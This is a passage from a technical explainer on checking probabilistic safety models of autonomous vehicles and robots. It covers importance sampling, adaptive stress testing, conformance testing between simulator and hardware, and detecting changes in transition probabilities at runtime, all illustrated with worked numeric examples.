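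The model's accident rate can also match the system's because errors cancel. For example, the model may give a cell a risk of 2% when half of the runs start from states in it with a risk of 4% and half from states with no risk. The system's average is then also 2%. Testing starting states separately and using several horizons makes such a coincidence less likely. Several horizons help because the error can change sign between them, as it did for the approaching car.

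### Accidents too rare to count

Engineers most want a model when accidents are rare, because direct simulation then takes too long, both to estimate the risk and to check the model's answer. They can instead check the model on more common events that lead up to an accident, such as a gap of less than 10 metres between cars. A model that gets near misses wrong probably gets crashes wrong too. It can still get crashes wrong if it gets near misses right, since a car may behave quite differently once its tyres start to slide.

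*Importance sampling* makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and corrects for this in the count. In an earlier example, an accident required three independent faults, each of which occurs in 1% of runs, so the accident rate was one in a million. Suppose the engineer sets the simulator to produce each fault in half of the runs:

1. All three faults now occur together in one run out of eight, so 1,000 runs contain about 125 accidents.
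2. Each accident counts as (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 of an accident, because that is how much less likely the three faults are in reality.
3. The estimated rate is 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or one in a million.

The standard error is about 8% of the estimate. Direct simulation would need some 140 million runs for the same precision.

The engineer has to know the true fault probabilities and which faults to make more frequent. If a patch of ice can also cause the accident and the simulator produces ice at its ordinary, very low rate, 1,000 runs will probably contain no accidents caused by ice. The estimate is then too low, and this can't be detected from the 8%.

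*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way a system can fail. A learning program chooses the disturbances in each run. It is rewarded for causing an accident and penalized for using unlikely disturbances. If the disturbances come from a finite list, the probability of any one sequence that leads to an accident is a lower limit on the true risk. Suppose the program finds such a sequence with a probability of 1 in 100,000, but the model's estimate of the total risk from the same starting state is 1 in 1,000,000. That estimate is too low by at least a factor of ten. A search that finds nothing doesn't confirm the model, because the risk may be spread over thousands of sequences, each very unlikely.

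### From the simulator to the machine

If the engineer built the model from a simulator and tests it on the same simulator, both can contain the same mistake, such as too much grip on a wet road. *Conformance testing* looks for such mistakes by giving two systems the same input and measuring how far apart their outputs are. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, extend this to systems that behave randomly. They call two systems conformant if

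Prob(d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two outputs over a whole run and d is a measure of distance, for example the largest gap between them at any moment.

With this choice of d, the robustness values of the two runs differ by at most d. Suppose a simulated car keeps at least 3 metres more than the required gap in 98% of runs, and the simulated and real outputs stay within 2 metres of each other in 95% of paired runs. The real car then has at least 1 metre to spare in at least 93% of runs, because the first condition fails in 2% of runs and the second in 5%, so at most 7% of runs fail either one.

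To find ε, the engineer makes paired runs and sorts the distances. With 99 pairs and δ = 0.05, ε is the 95th smallest distance. The method works for any distribution of distances, but it requires at least 1/δ − 1 pairs. For a δ of one in a million, that is 999,999 pairs, which would take a real car making 50-second runs about 19 months of nonstop driving.

Qin and colleagues tested the method on pairs of simulations, usually of the same vehicle with two different controllers. For a simple steered vehicle, the two paths stayed within 0.71 of each other in 95% of runs. The first controller satisfied its requirement by at least 0.30 in 95% of runs, so the theorem guarantees only that the second misses it by at most 0.41 in 90% of runs. That guarantee was too weak to show that the second controller was safe, although the controller satisfied the requirement by at least 0.11 in 95% of runs.

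The looseness is even clearer for a simulated F-16 that must stay above an altitude of 1,000 (presumably feet). Both controllers kept an average margin of 62.3 in the worst 1% of runs. Their outputs differed by an average of 200.3 in the worst 1% of cases, so the corresponding theorem for averages guarantees only that the second controller violates the limit by at most 138 on average in its worst 1% of runs. Allowing for a violation was justified for two learned lane-keeping controllers. In their worst 1% of runs, the first kept an average margin of 0.31, but the second violated the requirement by an average of 0.88.

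The measure also counts randomness as disagreement. Suppose a car is equally likely to stop at any point in a 10-metre stretch. A perfect simulator draws its own stopping point independently, so the two are within 1 metre of each other in only 19% of paired runs. Comparing the accident rates of the two systems avoids this problem. Qin and colleagues object that two systems can have the same rate but behave completely differently. That matters to an engineer who wants to check other requirements later, but comparing rates is better when only a single accident probability is needed.

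None of these experiments involved hardware. Peper and colleagues also worked only in simulation, but plan to apply their method to racing drones and landing aircraft. A survey, *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), describes a real-world trial of underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks. The vehicles did better with policies computed using a probabilistic model checker than with existing hand-designed policies. This is good evidence that the model can be used to tell better policies from worse ones, but weaker evidence that its probabilities are accurate, since a model that doubled every risk would rank the policies in the same order.

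A modest hardware trial can provide better evidence about single steps than about accidents. A hundred accident-free trips of 30 seconds show only that the accident rate is below about 3%. At ten steps per second, the same trips contain 30,000 steps. Divided evenly among the 50 most visited cells, they give 600 steps per cell, enough to estimate a probability near one-half to within 0.04. The engineer can also use these steps for the memory test. The dangerous cells are the hardest to check because a careful test driver avoids them.

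### When the system changes in service

A model that passes every test can still become wrong as tyres wear, sensors age and software updates change the controller. The engineer can keep counting transitions during operation, but if most of the data is old, the estimated probabilities respond slowly to a recent change. Suppose a transition has a probability of 0.3 for 500 observations, then 0.7 for the next 100. The estimate from all 600 observations would be only about 0.37.

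Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe a method that looks for such jumps. It starts with a range for the probability, such as 0.2 to 0.4, and a range for how many observations this initial belief is worth, such as 10 to 300. Each bound is a weighted average of the initial belief and the observed frequency. If 30 of the first 100 observations are transitions of the kind in question, the new interval runs from

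(300 × 0.2 + 30) / 400 = 0.225 to (300 × 0.4 + 30) / 400 = 0.375.

If there are 70 instead, the observed frequency lies above the initial range. The lower bound still gives the belief a weight of 300, but the upper bound now gives it a weight of only 10:

(300 × 0.2 + 70) / 400 = 0.325 and (10 × 0.4 + 70) / 110 = 0.673.

The interval is now wider than it was before any data arrived, and it still excludes 0.7. The method treats a widening interval as a sign of a possible change. It then estimates when the change happened and starts a new interval from the data after that point. Because the method runs this slower analysis only after such a warning, it can operate alongside the system.

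Zhao and colleagues tried the method on simulated sequences in which the probability starts at 0.3 and changes after 500 observations:

| New probability | Observations until detection | Estimated time of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 190 | 504 |
| 0.5 | 476 | 492 |
| 0.4 | not detected | – |
| 0.7, returning to 0.3 after 100 observations | not detected | – |

These results follow from the initial range, because the overall average has to rise above 0.4 before the interval can widen. That takes about 167 observations with a new probability of 0.7, and about 500 with 0.5. With 0.4, the average approaches the limit but isn't expected to cross it. When Zhao and colleagues used only the latest 500 observations, they detected the change to 0.4 as well. With a narrower initial range, they detected the brief jump to 0.7 but missed the return to 0.3. Combining the two settings produced four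 false alarms in a sequence with no change. The paper shows only one sequence for each case, so it gives no rates of false alarms or missed changes. The betting test by Kurečka and colleagues limits the chance of a false alarm, but it doesn't estimate when the change happened or what the new probability is.

In another simulation, after 300 seconds, a sensor on an underwater vehicle slowed from six measurements per second to two. The method detected the change at 358 seconds and estimated that it had happened at 299 seconds. The vehicle's controller could then choose another sensor and send the vehicle back over the stretch it had measured too sparsely.

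A simpler approach is to let old observations lose weight gradually. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) does this for a robot that helps people dress. The weight of an observation shrinks by a factor of α with each unit of time. With α = 1.01 and one observation per unit, the weight halves about every 70 observations. The robot's software inserts the new estimates into formulas for the required probabilities that were worked out in advance, so it doesn't need to run a model checker. But with this α, the estimate never becomes more precise than an average of about 200 observations, and an event that occurs once in 1,000 steps will usually be missing from the data that still count.

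*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also updates the intervals with each new batch of data, and reports that this works well in an environment that may change. Skurka and colleagues adapted this updating rule for their monitors. They also test the monitor during learning and refine the model where its risk estimates are too uncertain. But the states and possible transitions must be known in advance, so new data can correct the probabilities but can't split a badly chosen cell.

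When engineers know conditions are about to change, they can run a trial in the new environment to check whether the old intervals still apply. Peper and colleagues count the new readings in each cell, draw many sets of probabilities that are plausible given these counts, and calculate the share that lies within the old intervals. The typical share was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four trials without any change, and zero in ten trials with a systematic error in the agent's estimates of the waypoint's position.

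The changed environments were easy to recognise, since the agent's success rate in them had fallen to between 2.5% and 50.5%. Peper and colleagues left out milder changes because they couldn't be sure whether the model still applied. Their overall score is the median over all cells, so almost half of the cells could be far outside their intervals without lowering it. The median keeps cells with few readings from dominating the result, but the dangerous cells often have few readings.

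Changes in rare transitions are the hardest to notice in service. Suppose the chance of moving from a certain cell to a crash rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The change becomes reasonably clear only after about 300 visits to the cell, which would produce three crashes on average where the old model predicts 0.3. If the car enters that cell on one trip in ten, 300 visits take about 3,000 trips.
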